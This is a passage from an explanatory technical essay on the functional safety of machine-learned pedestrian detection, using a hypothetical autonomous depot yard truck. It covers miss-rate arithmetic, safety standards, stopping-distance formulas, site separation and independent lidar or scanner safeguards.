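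The fourth step, writing loss scenarios, would have exposed the reclassification problem. The analyst has to explain how the process model could show a walking person as stationary, which requires finding out what the tracking software does when the class changes. Applying the guideword "intermittent" to an object's class leads to the same question faster. The crash isn't independent evidence for that guideword, though, because Molloy and McDermid added it in light of past malfunctions and use this crash to illustrate it. An ML FMEA might have revealed that the training data included too few people with bicycles, but it probably wouldn't have revealed the rule about discarding history, because that was a design decision.

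A second design decision was to hold back braking for one second after the software recognised an emergency, which in this crash happened 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene during the delay. In STPA's terms, Uber had dealt with "braking given when it does harm" by creating "braking given too late". The perception methods would have missed this problem, but an analyst using STPA's "wrong time" category would find it almost at once.

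That person got no alert when the delay began. A diagram of the control structure would have shown an operator responsible for emergencies but no signal to alert the operator when one began. An alert did sound 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision and began only a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It found that the company had removed a layer of protection by switching off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking.

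Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only soften an impact. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is plausible given the distances, but this scenario was by then the best known in the industry, so success on it is weak evidence that the software could handle scenarios Uber had not yet found.

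## Calculating how often perception may fail

Hazard analysis gives the yard truck's designer a list of ways the detector could miss someone. To decide which of them are acceptable in the present design, the designer needs a limit on how often harm may happen and a way to turn that limit into a requirement on the detector.

The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Engineers can't set that level alone. The committee expects companies, regulators and the public to take part, and notes that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use. Suppose everyone involved with the yard truck has agreed to tolerate one collision with a person per 1,000 truck-years. At that rate, a company running 1,000 of these trucks would expect about one collision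 a year, which some people would still find too many.

An encounter is one occasion on which the truck must detect a person and slow or stop to avoid harm. Assume 20 encounters a day on 300 working days, or 6,000 a year. Assume also that the detector misses the person for the whole approach once in 1,000 encounters, which sounds respectable. That leaves 6 encounters a year in which the truck keeps going, and nothing else in the present design would stop it. In general:

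collisions per year = N × p × h

Here N is the number of encounters per year, p is the chance that the detector misses the person for the whole approach, and h is the chance that such a miss ends in a collision. The value of h is 1 by the definition of an encounter. The target of 0.001 collisions a year requires p to be no more than 0.001 / 6,000, or one in 6 million. The assumed detector misses people 6,000 times as often as this limit allows.

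The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion barely depends on them. With 5 encounters a day the requirement would be one in 1.5 million, and with 80 it would be one in 24 million. If people jumped clear nine times out of ten, h would be 0.1 and the requirement one in 600,000, though a designer who counts on that is relying on the people in danger to protect themselves.

### Why accuracy per image does not give this figure

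Developers usually report how often the detector finds a person in a single image, and rarely report p. Calculating p from that rate as if the images were independent can give a number that is far too low. Suppose the detector finds a person in 90% of images, and the truck takes 20 images before the last point at which it can stop. If the images were independent, the chance of missing the person in all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At 6,000 encounters a year, the truck would miss someone about once every 17 quadrillion years, which is about a million times the age of the universe.

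The 20 images are not independent samples, because they all show the same crouching worker in the same glare. Two detectors can both score 90% per image and still differ in how often they miss someone for a whole approach. If a detector misses every tenth image of each person, it never misses a whole approach. Another might detect nine out of ten people in every image but never detect the tenth person. A score of 90% per image is therefore compatible with missing a person throughout an encounter anywhere from never to one time in ten.

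Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a per-image requirement for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety target allows a missed sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The detector processes 12 images, and the software confirms a sign if the detector found it in at least 6 of them. Pai treats the images as independent, so if m is the chance of a miss in one image, the chance of missing the sign is the binomial probability of 7 or more misses in 12:

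P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

This meets the target as long as m stays below about 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

Suppose a detector misses ordinary signs in 9% of images, and one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the detector never finds it. The average miss rate is 9.1% per image, which is within the requirement, but the detector completely misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. The paper defends assuming independence when writing the requirements but rules it out when checking them. It also keeps a separate requirement on whole taxi operations, so thorough testing could still reveal the problem with faded signs, but the per-image miss rate would not.

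It is easier to defend independence within a single condition. *The missing link* (2021), which deals with safety cases for automated driving, takes this approach to sequences of errors that together become hazardous. If rain disturbs the measured position of an oncoming car, each error may be independent of the last, given the rain. The yard truck's designer can likewise sort encounters by condition and add up the results:

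p = Σ (share of encounters in condition c) × (chance of missing the whole approach in c)

Rare conditions can account for most of this sum. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a worker crouching in the truck's path, and the detector misses half of those workers for the entire encounter, these cases alone would add one miss per 20,000 encounters, which is 300 times the allowance for all conditions together.

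The designer therefore needs test results for whole approaches. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another could avoid a collision despite a low average detection rate, provided each gap in detection was short. The length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the average rate did. A sensible test of the truck would check whether the driving software had a usable position for the person before the last point at which the truck could stop. The test need not count a single dropped image halfway through as a miss, but it must count a late report as one. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out that some test methods date each result back to when the sensor recorded the data. This leaves computing time out of the score, so a detector that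 reports too late appears to be on time.

### Averages and the people closest to the truck

An average can also mislead if it covers the wrong people. Researchers commonly rank pedestrian detectors on a "reasonable" subset of street images, which excludes anyone more than 35% hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that people in the background dominate this subset. They also show a case where it leaves out someone standing directly in front of the car.

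Safety-weighted measures count a missed person more heavily if the machine would have had to react to them. Feifel and colleagues calculated that a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs about 22 metres to stop, including a safety margin. They then separately scored the detection of clearly visible people within that distance. The test images contained 348 such people and 1,269 clearly visible people further away.

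This changed the ranking of the four detector designs they tested, each trained 11 times. They also stopped counting badly placed boxes around real pedestrians as false alarms. The design that ranked second on the usual score then ranked last at detecting nearby people, and the design that had ranked last did almost as well as the winner.

They also looked for the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest nearby people. At these thresholds, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found all 348 people, and the other seven missed one each. But these thresholds also caused many false alarms. Even the detector with the fewest reported an average of 0.48 nonexistent people per image, and a truck that braked for a false alarm in every second image would hardly move.

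The measure has a weakness that matters in a freight depot. Feifel and colleagues estimate distance from a person's height in the image, assuming a real height of 1.7 metres, so a crouching worker well within braking distance can end up in the background group. They put people who are mostly hidden in separate categories. A measure for the yard truck would have to use distance along the ground and include a worker whose legs are the only part visible under a trailer.

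### Miss rates in recent tests

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of how often detectors miss pedestrians. It tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians, each at least 60 pixels tall, in 31 European cities. With a score threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of the pedestrians on average, ranging from 6% for the best detector to 42% for the worst. With no threshold, the best detector still missed 1.2%.

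A depot might ask for a higher threshold to reduce false stops, but raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the miss rate of one general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, from 20% to 31%. The best detector was an older design pretrained on large, varied datasets, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) measured how often detectors missed people in KITTI, a set of images from German roads, and found a wide gap in miss rates between visible and hidden people. The table gives these figures and the effects of posture and viewing angle, averaged over the eight detectors at a threshold of 0.25.

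| Condition | Misses in single images | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Largely hidden, compared with fully visible | 27% instead of 3% | Onyenweaku and colleagues |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | 21 percentage points more | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | 12 points more | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| Legs straight and together, compared with bent or apart | 7 points more | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
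| Side view, compared with back view | 6 points more | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |

Most of these conditions last for the whole approach. Someone walking across the truck's path stays side-on, and someone standing behind a pallet keeps their legs hidden. The figures are rates per image, so p can't be read from them. But they indicate the conditions in which whole-approach misses are probably most common, and the test programme should start with those.

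Darkness is another lasting condition. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares clear weather, fog, rain and night, and finds detection least stable at night. In one night scene, the detector found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses. *MobileOcc* (2025), a paper on a dataset for mobile robots, reports a manual check of 300 images in which the detector found fewer people at night but still produced few false alarms. An operator who judged the detector by its false alarms would not notice the decline.

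A change of place can affect a detector as much as a change of light. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested a detector trained on KITTI on 350 street images from Lagos. Its score on a common measure that combines misses and false alarms fell from 0.88 to 0.45. A detector trained on a different street dataset, CityPersons, scored 0.74 on the same Lagos images. The datasets differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the gap, but a depot that buys a detector based on its published score should expect a different result in its own yard.

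### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Functional safety standards already set numerical limits for equipment that protects people. ISO 13849-1, for machine control systems, defines performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For frequently used safety functions, both limit the average rate of dangerous failures per hour.

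| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | No level |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b and c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | No level | SIL 4 |

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains that IEC 61508 counts failures per use, rather than per hour, for functions that are seldom needed. The truck has 6,000 encounters a year, so failures of its braking function are counted per hour. If the truck works ten hours a day, the target of one collision in 1,000 truck-years is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the band for PL d and SIL 2. This is an ordinary requirement for a machine, and robots that work beside people commonly have to meet PL d. The assumed detector, with 6 misses in 3,000 hours, fails at 2 × 10⁻³ per hour, 20 times the upper limit of the lowest level.

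Conventional equipment fails far less often. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a Siemens example of an emergency stop in which the controller contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 200 million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate because relays and circuits fail at fairly stable rates, duplicate channels seldom fail together, and self-tests find most faults before anyone needs the safety function. In the Siemens example, self-tests catch at least 99% of the stop device's dangerous faults.

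A trained detector has none of these properties. A miss doesn't trigger a self-test, because the detector is working as built. The number of people it misses per hour also depends on the yard. If twice as many people cross the truck's route, the detector misses twice as many per hour, while a relay's rate of wear stays roughly the same. A detector's "failures per hour" figure therefore applies only to a particular place and its traffic, and no longer holds when either changes.

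The standards don't assign a failure rate to ordinary software either. Pai explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and require a more rigorous development process where the consequences of failure are worse. That process checks code against a specification, which a learned model lacks. Buyers should be wary when a supplier says that the computer running the detector meets PL d. The claim may be true but mean only that the electronics will rarely fail, which doesn't cover a working computer that fails to detect a worker.

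In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) have come closest to an hourly figure for learned perception. Their software uses two cameras to predict where each part of a person's body could be until the robot arm has stopped, and adds a margin of error around each predicted position. The robot moves only if its path stays clear of all these regions. They multiply the number of safety checks per hour (900,000) by the chance that a prediction is wrong and by the chance that a wrong prediction leads to contact. With 99.999% confidence, the result is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just within the limit for PL d.

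Successive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so the images are not treated as independent. The sample size is reduced to allow for this overlap before the chance of a wrong prediction is calculated. The chance of contact comes from a simulation that placed the wrong predictions at random around the robot 265 billion times and produced four dangerous failures.

The 99.999% result is impressive, but it applies to a much narrower range of conditions than a reader might assume. All the test movements came from one person in a laboratory dataset, and the analysis leaves out movements faster than 2 metres per second. Random placement also removes any link between how close a person is to the robot and how hard they are to see, though a real arm can block a camera's view of someone beside it. Thumm and colleagues state that the bound holds for their test distribution and is necessary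 but not sufficient for PL d. The standard also requires a suitable architecture, fault detection and protection against common-cause failures, and their system has only one channel.

Some comparisons between learned models and safety standards are even looser. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹, and consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The first figure is per photograph and the second measures how often a safety function fails over time, so their ratio has no clear meaning. The conclusion still looks right for the yard truck, because the gap is a factor of 6,000 even when both figures are per encounter.

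### Are such probabilities spurious?

Leveson objects to this whole approach. According to Dobbe, she argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that there may be better ways to understand risk than probabilistic analysis. Complex systems that include people and organisations do not behave randomly enough for statistics alone to describe them. Dobbe adds that a single probability combines many dangerous scenarios without describing any of them, so nobody designs a safeguard for each.

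The yard truck illustrates this, since even a perfect detector can't see the worker behind the trailer, and a fence needs no detector. Unforeseen conditions are an even bigger problem for the calculation. Suppose some unexpected combination of weather and clothing makes the detector fail completely, and occurs once in ten years. The detector would then miss a worker in one encounter in 60,000, which is 100 times the allowance. A designer who claims one miss in 6 million is claiming that no such condition exists, and no practical amount of testing in the yard would prove that.

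Leveson's objection rules out using a small calculated probability as proof that a machine is safe. It is much weaker against using a large one as proof that a machine is unsafe, because unforeseen conditions can only add to the misses that designers already know about. If crouching workers alone account for one miss in 20,000 encounters, the true rate is at least that high, so the detector fails the requirement.

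The same arithmetic can rule out proposed improvements before anyone pays for them. A detector that missed a tenth as many encounters would still leave 0.6 unprotected encounters a year. Adding a supervisor who catches nine out of ten of those would leave 0.06, which is 60 times the target, even on the generous assumption that the supervisor and the detector never fail for the same reason. If the detector stays as it is, the rest of the design can fail in at most one of every 6,000 encounters that the detector misses to meet the target.

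The designer can also reduce N. If people encountered the moving truck once a year instead of 6,000 times, a detector that misses one encounter in 1,000 would just meet the target, provided the people who still came near the truck were no harder to detect than those who no longer did.

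## Removing the hazard through layout, speed, force and operating limits

There are four ways to make perception failures less harmful without improving the detector. The depot can reduce the number of encounters by keeping people away from the truck. The designer can make the truck slower, or make it lighter and weaker. The depot and the designer can also agree to use it only in places and conditions that suit its perception. All four reduce output and still depend on assumptions about the yard.

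### Separating people from the truck

Suppose the depot moves its footpaths and staff parking to the far side of the building, fences off the truck's route, and has dock workers load trailers only from inside. People now encounter the moving truck 12 times a year instead of 6,000, mostly when inspecting it or dealing with a stuck trailer. If the detector still misses one encounter in 1,000, unprotected encounters fall from 6 a year to 0.012, or about one every 83 years.

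That is a 500-fold improvement with the same detector. The result is still 12 times the target of 0.001, but ordinary equipment could close the remaining gap. The rest of the design can now fail in one of every 12 encounters that the detector misses and still meet the target, up from one in 6,000.

The new footpath is inherently safe design and the fence is a guard, but neither has to detect anyone.

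Mines with driverless machines already work this way. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019, confirmed as current in 2024) uses the term "autonomous operating zone" for a designated area where machines may run autonomously. In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum advises planners to consider separate roads for light vehicles with drivers. Planners are also asked to consider where they put fuel stations, workshops and break rooms, since each gives people a reason to enter the zone.

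Fields often have no fence, so a farm machine may wander out of its work area. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) sets design principles for systems that keep a machine inside a physical or virtual boundary. Unlike a ditch or a solid kerb, a virtual boundary works only while the machine knows where it is. If the machine relies on learned perception for that, a perception failure could let it drive among people who have no reason to expect it.

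Separation costs money, takes up land and makes people walk further. Dock workers may have to wait for the truck to leave before they can reach a trailer. But separation can allow the machine to go faster. According to Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks permits higher speeds in "restricted zones" if the designer analyses the hazards in detail and takes additional measures.

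The main assumption is that the zone stays nearly empty. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, points out that people can still be near a machine with nobody on board, because they come to inspect and repair machines, maintain roads and service other vehicles. The regulator therefore wants mines to consider controls on both entering and leaving the zone.

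The people who still enter are also unlikely to be typical pedestrians. One might be a fitter kneeling beside a wheel, whom a detector tends to miss. If the detector missed one in ten of the 12 remaining encounters, there would be 1.2 unprotected encounters a year, and separation would have reduced them fivefold instead of 500-fold. The depot should therefore stop the truck before a fitter goes in. Leaving a gate open also invalidates the calculation, because it lets everyday pedestrians back in.

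Keeping vehicles apart depends on up-to-date maps and plans as well as fences. PACE Today, an Australian trade publication, reported that an autonomous truck and a human-driven water cart collided, leaving the cart's driver with minor injuries. The site had inadequate processes for managing changes to the roads in the control system. The cart had a system for showing the truck's path, but the driver did not know what the truck was about to do.

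### Choosing a speed from which the truck can stop

Where people and the truck do share the tarmac, the truck should be able to stop within the distance at which it detects them. It first travels some way at full speed while the software and brakes react, and then slows down. Let v be its speed, t the delay, a the braking deceleration, R the detection range and m a safety margin. The condition is:

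v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ R − m

Solving for the highest permitted speed gives:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a(R − m))

With a range of 25 metres, a margin of 2 metres, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², the truck's speed limit is 10.3 m/s, or 37 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 10 metres, the limit falls to 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h. At 37 km/h in that fog, the truck would travel more than 5 metres before its brakes took effect, and would hit someone standing 10 metres ahead at about 32 km/h.

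Driverless industrial trucks must already meet a similar condition. According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, the brakes should be able to stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection, and the truck should also stop if it exceeds its rated speed. The standard itself, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), includes mandatory requirements for preparing the zones where these trucks operate, so the site is part of the safety design.

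The formula above assumes that the person stands still. Engineers who design robot cells usually add the distance a person could walk towards the machine before it stops. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use this version, where w is the person's speed:

v·t + w(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) ≤ R − m

Here, w is 1.6 m/s, a worst-case walking speed from ISO 13855, the standard on where to position safeguards. The table applies both formulas to the yard truck and changes one assumption at a time.

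| Assumption | Top speed with 25 m range | Top speed with 10 m range |
|---|---|---|
| Person stands still | 37 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Person walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s | 32 km/h | 15 km/h |
| Person runs towards the truck at 4 m/s | 25 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Person stands still, wet tarmac limits braking to 2 m/s² | 31 km/h | 17 km/h |
| Person stands still, delay is 1 second | 33 km/h | 16 km/h |

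The row for a running person goes beyond ISO 13855, which excludes running, jumping and falling and covers only people aged 14 and over. The 2024 edition adds a calculation for mobile machines when the designer doesn't know which direction a person will come from, as is normal in a yard. The designer still has to allow for people running, such as a lorry driver sprinting to the cab in the rain.

R needs more care than the rest of the calculation. It should be the distance at which the detector has already found nearly everyone, in the worst conditions in which the truck is allowed to drive at that speed. If 25 metres is only the average distance at first detection, the truck will detect many people too late to stop. The delay must also include the time taken by any extra images that the tracking step needs before it accepts a detection.

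R also can't exceed the distance the cameras can see. If a person could step out from behind a trailer 5 metres ahead, the formula limits speed to 3 m/s (11 km/h), however good the detector is.

A machine can also slow down when it can't identify what is ahead. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres away. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, because the object may be easier to identify at short range. For the yard truck, this would mean treating an unidentified object as a person until the detector has good evidence that it is something else.

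Slower driving may reduce output less than expected when driving is a small part of the job. Suppose a typical job involves 300 metres of driving and five minutes of coupling, docking and uncoupling. Driving at 20 km/h instead of 37 adds about 25 seconds, making the job 8% longer. On a long mine haul road, where driving takes up most of the job, the same reduction in speed would nearly halve output.

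This calculation protects people whom the truck detects late, but not the crouching worker whom it never detects. The detection range for that worker is zero, so the formula has no solution. Slower driving gives such a person more time to get away and makes an impact less severe, but the detector still misses 6 encounters a year.

### Limiting mass and contact force

If people share the space and the machine may never detect them, the remaining option is to make contact harmless, an established approach for robot arms. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which covers industrial robot cells, has a mandatory annex on the distance a robot must keep from people under speed and separation monitoring. It also has an advisory annex on contact limits for power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them. The limits distinguish quasi-static contact, which traps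 part of the body, from transient contact, in which the body can move away.

A companion standard from the same year relaxes the control-system requirements for weak robots because they can do less harm. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their control systems usually need only performance level b, which allows roughly ten times as many dangerous failures per hour as level d. The equipment maker IDEC says the class depends on the moving arm's mass, maximum force and maximum speed.

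The physics of a collision shows why this approach works for a small robot and not for a truck. When a machine of mass M hits a person of mass m who is free to move, the energy that the impact can put into deforming the body and the machine is at most:

E = ½ · [M·m/(M + m)] · v²

The expression in brackets cannot exceed the person's mass. For a 75 kg person, it is 74.8 kg with a 30-tonne truck and 74.4 kg with a 10-tonne truck, so removing 20 tonnes makes almost no difference. With a 25 kg cart, it is about 19 kg. Reducing the machine's mass therefore helps in this kind of collision only when the machine weighs about as much as a person or less, whereas halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter at any mass.

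The result is different if the person is trapped against a loading dock, because the truck's full mass counts. A 30-tonne truck rolling at 0.5 m/s, less than half walking pace, would need an average force of 37,500 newtons to stop within 10 centimetres. That is nearly the weight of 4 tonnes, so no soft bumper of that thickness could make the contact safe.

Force limits reduce the payload a machine can carry and the speed it can travel. If the depot replaced the yard truck with carts carrying 50 kg each, moving one 24-tonne load would take 480 trips. Force limits are therefore impractical for the truck, but its designer should still ask whether lighter machines could do some of the work, such as carrying parcels and tools between buildings.

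Force limiting can protect people the machine fails to detect, provided the designer has foreseen what will touch whom. Even a low-force arm can cut someone if it is holding a knife. ISO therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot" and assesses the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. Its examples of payloads include a small hot metal bolt, which could hurt someone, and a large box of paper tissues, which would not.

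### Narrowing the operating limits

A machine's operating limits, known for road vehicles as the operational design domain, are the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Narrowing these limits removes the conditions in which perception is weakest. The Western Australian code lists stopping work in bad weather among its primary controls, and robotaxi companies restrict the roads their cars may use.

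An operating limit helps more when the misses are concentrated in the conditions it excludes. Suppose a fifth of the yard truck's 6,000 encounters a year happen after dark, and they account for 3 of the 6 misses. Parking the truck at dusk would halve the misses but lose a fifth of the working hours. If the depot moved that work into the daytime and the number of encounters stayed the same, there would be 3.75 misses a year. Even 3 misses a year is 3,000 times the target, so an operating limit can't replace separation, though it is worth having as well.

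Relying on operating limits also assumes that something reliably detects when the machine has reached one. The National Academies warn that a check on operating conditions may itself use learned perception, for example to measure light or look for fog, and will then make errors. If a truck's cameras fail to detect fog, the truck will continue at 37 km/h.

Limits that simple equipment can check are therefore better. A clock set to local sunset can keep the truck parked at night, and a visibility meter on a mast can measure fog without having to detect people. A limit such as "only where nobody is crouching" would be useless, because checking it requires the same detector that misses crouching people.

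Operating limits tend to loosen over time. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that people may be tempted to broaden the use of autonomous machines without proper risk management, which can weaken existing controls or hide the need for new ones. For example, during a busy December, a manager at the depot might propose running the truck for an extra hour after sunset. This should require the same analysis as a change to the brakes, because it changes the conditions the safety calculation is based on.

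### Letting the camera advise the engineer

Learned perception can also help set these limits without enforcing them. Bajrami and colleagues tested this in two working robot cells at two companies. In each cell, a conventional laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot. The robot slows down as someone approaches and stops if they enter the field.

A large field gives the robot room to stop, so it can move fast, but passers-by keep walking into the field and stopping the robot. A small field causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is designed.

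Bajrami and colleagues therefore installed a depth camera and used a learned model to track where people went over several shifts. They replayed the recorded paths against each field size that the layout allowed, counted the stops each would have caused, and looked for the size with the lowest total cost:

cost = cₛ·λ + cₚ·(1 − v/v₀)

λ is the rate of stops, v is the speed the field permits, and v₀ is the robot's normal speed. The weights cₛ and cₚ express how much production time is lost by stopping and by running slowly. In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance by about 17%, from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

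The camera is not connected to the robot's controls. It produces a proposal, which a safety engineer reviews and puts through the normal acceptance tests, and the laser scanner still provides the protection. If the camera miscounts people, the cell's field may be inefficient, but it must still satisfy the stopping-distance formula. The companies allowed the camera into their cells only on this condition.

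This argument holds as long as the engineer enforces the formula. It would fail if the engineer concluded from an empty patch on the camera's map that nobody ever goes there, because the model may have missed people. The camera's data can help the engineer choose among designs that are already safe, but it can't justify a field smaller than the formula requires.

Bajrami and colleagues call their figures only indicative because they come from two cells, and confidentiality agreements keep much of the data private. Other researchers have reported cuts in task time of up to 26.5% when the robot's controller adjusts the field continuously, but they assumed idealised perception. Using a camera for this in a real cell would make it part of the protection, so it would need evidence that it is reliable enough for that role.

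Only two companies agreed to try the system, and both were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the method would be most useful before a cell goes into service. The same applies to the depot, where moving a footpath is far cheaper on a drawing than after the fence is up. Cameras could record where people walk now to help the depot plan better paths, but the fence would enclose the truck's whole route regardless of what they recorded.

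### Do these limits defeat the purpose of using AI?

A truck that relies on learned perception is less useful if it may only drive slowly, in good weather and behind a fence. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robot systems, in which 75% of respondents said safety standards also limit the performance of collaborative robots.

The objection is strongest on public roads. Pedestrians, including children, can't be kept off city streets. If someone could step out 5 metres ahead, a car with a 0.5-second delay, a 2-metre margin and strong braking at 7 m/s² would have to pass every gap between parked cars no faster than 14 km/h. Human drivers don't slow down this much, and few people would use a robotaxi that did. Motorways are a partial exception because they already keep pedestrians out. ISO's zone standard for farm machines excludes operation on public roads,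 and its standard for robot cells excludes places open to the public.

The objection mostly fails in a depot, a mine or a factory, because the owner controls the site and is paying for work that has little to do with avoiding pedestrians. The yard truck still needs to find trailers that drivers have parked at odd angles, line up with them and reverse into a dock. Learned perception may be the best tool for that, and if it misjudges a trailer's position inside the fenced area, the usual result is a failed coupling or a dented bumper. If a simpler truck that follows a buried wire could do the same job once the people are gone, the depot should probably buy that truck instead.

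Many machines fall between these cases. A delivery robot in a hospital has to share the corridor with visitors, but it can be light and slow enough to do little harm if it bumps into someone. A city car has to be heavy enough to carry passengers, fast enough to be worth taking, and able to drive where people walk. None of the four measures can reduce the hazard much, so the car's safety depends far more on detecting people in time.

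## Adding protection that does not depend on the learned detector

Fencing off the yard truck's route would still leave 0.012 unprotected encounters a year, 12 times the target, and many sites can't keep people out at all. Something other than the detector has to stop the truck when the detector misses someone. The designer can wire a separate sensor to the brakes, let a simple program override the driving software, or filter that software's commands. A separate sensor disrupts the truck's work most and a filter least, but the filter needs the most information about the surroundings, so it relies more on perception.

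### A scanner wired to the brakes

The simplest choice is a safety-rated laser scanner, which already guards many robot cells and driverless carts. It sweeps laser pulses across a flat plane and times the reflections to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. It then compares these distances with a stored outline around the truck, called the protective field. If it detects anything inside the field, it cuts the signal that holds the brakes open, and the truck stops. A broken cable or a loss of power cuts the same signal, and the driving software can't restore it.

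The scanner doesn't classify objects, so it can't misclassify a person as a pallet. It uses only distances and the truck's speed and steering angle, so that it can switch to a longer field when the truck drives faster.

The scanner's range limits the truck's speed, because protective fields often reach less than 10 metres. With the braking figures assumed earlier, a 10-metre field protects a standing person only if the truck drives at 20 km/h or slower, and a 5-metre field only at 11 km/h or slower. Makers also rate many of these scanners for indoor use only, so the depot would need one certified for rain and sunlight.

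The truck also has to back up to docks and couple to trailers, and the scanner would stop it every time. Designers usually shrink the scanner's field or switch it off for the last few metres, where workers crouch beside landing legs. An interlock would have to protect those workers by holding the truck while anyone is working at a trailer.

### A checker that can overrule the driving software

In the doer/checker pattern, a complex "doer" drives the machine and a simpler "checker" can block its actions. The Simplex architecture adds a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the doer is blocked. Engineers then don't need to understand how the complex part works, because safety depends on a part they can analyse.

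This works only if the checker has its own information. Suppose the truck's checker confirms that the truck can stop before reaching each person on the detector's list. It would catch a planner that drives too fast towards someone on the list. But if the detector missed a crouching worker, the checker could approve a plan that hits the worker. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier Simplex designs for cars dealt with faults in control and planning, but not with gross lapses in perception.

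They gave their checker a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances in many directions and at many heights, and an algorithm with no machine learning. It works in four steps:

1. The algorithm compares neighbouring laser points. Where the slope between them is steep, it marks an obstacle, and where the slope is gentle, it marks ground.
2. It checks whether the learned detector's list covers each obstacle.
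3. For any obstacle that the list leaves out, it calculates where the obstacle could move before the car can stop.
4. If the car's path crosses that region, the checker brakes.

The checker detects which space is occupied without identifying what occupies it. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that avoiding a collision requires only this information. Because the rule is geometric, they could also calculate the smallest obstacle the checker is guaranteed to find at each distance. For one real car's lidar, that obstacle was under half a metre tall at every distance up to 75 metres. The guarantee therefore covers a crouching worker within that range, but may not cover someone lying on the tarmac.

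The stopping formula used for the yard truck then converts the guaranteed range into a speed limit. In their simulation, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to detecting the back of a car from about 21 metres. They simulated 2,400 approaches to a stationary vehicle and deleted the vehicle from the learned detector's output in a third of them. Runs with the deletion had the same outcomes as a car that braked from the start when the speed was below the limit, but there were more collisions above it.

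The researchers also tested the algorithm on recorded street data containing 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two, which left no real misses. Even if all 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses would only support a miss rate below about one in 2,500. The cases are far from independent because they come from 16 clear-weather scenes and often show the same obstacle in successive frames, so the geometric analysis is better evidence than this test.

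That analysis has gaps that matter in a yard. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away. It excludes anything closer than the point where the lowest laser beam meets the ground, such as a worker right beside the bumper. The analysis also leaves out the later steps that group points and filter noise, either of which could discard a real obstacle.

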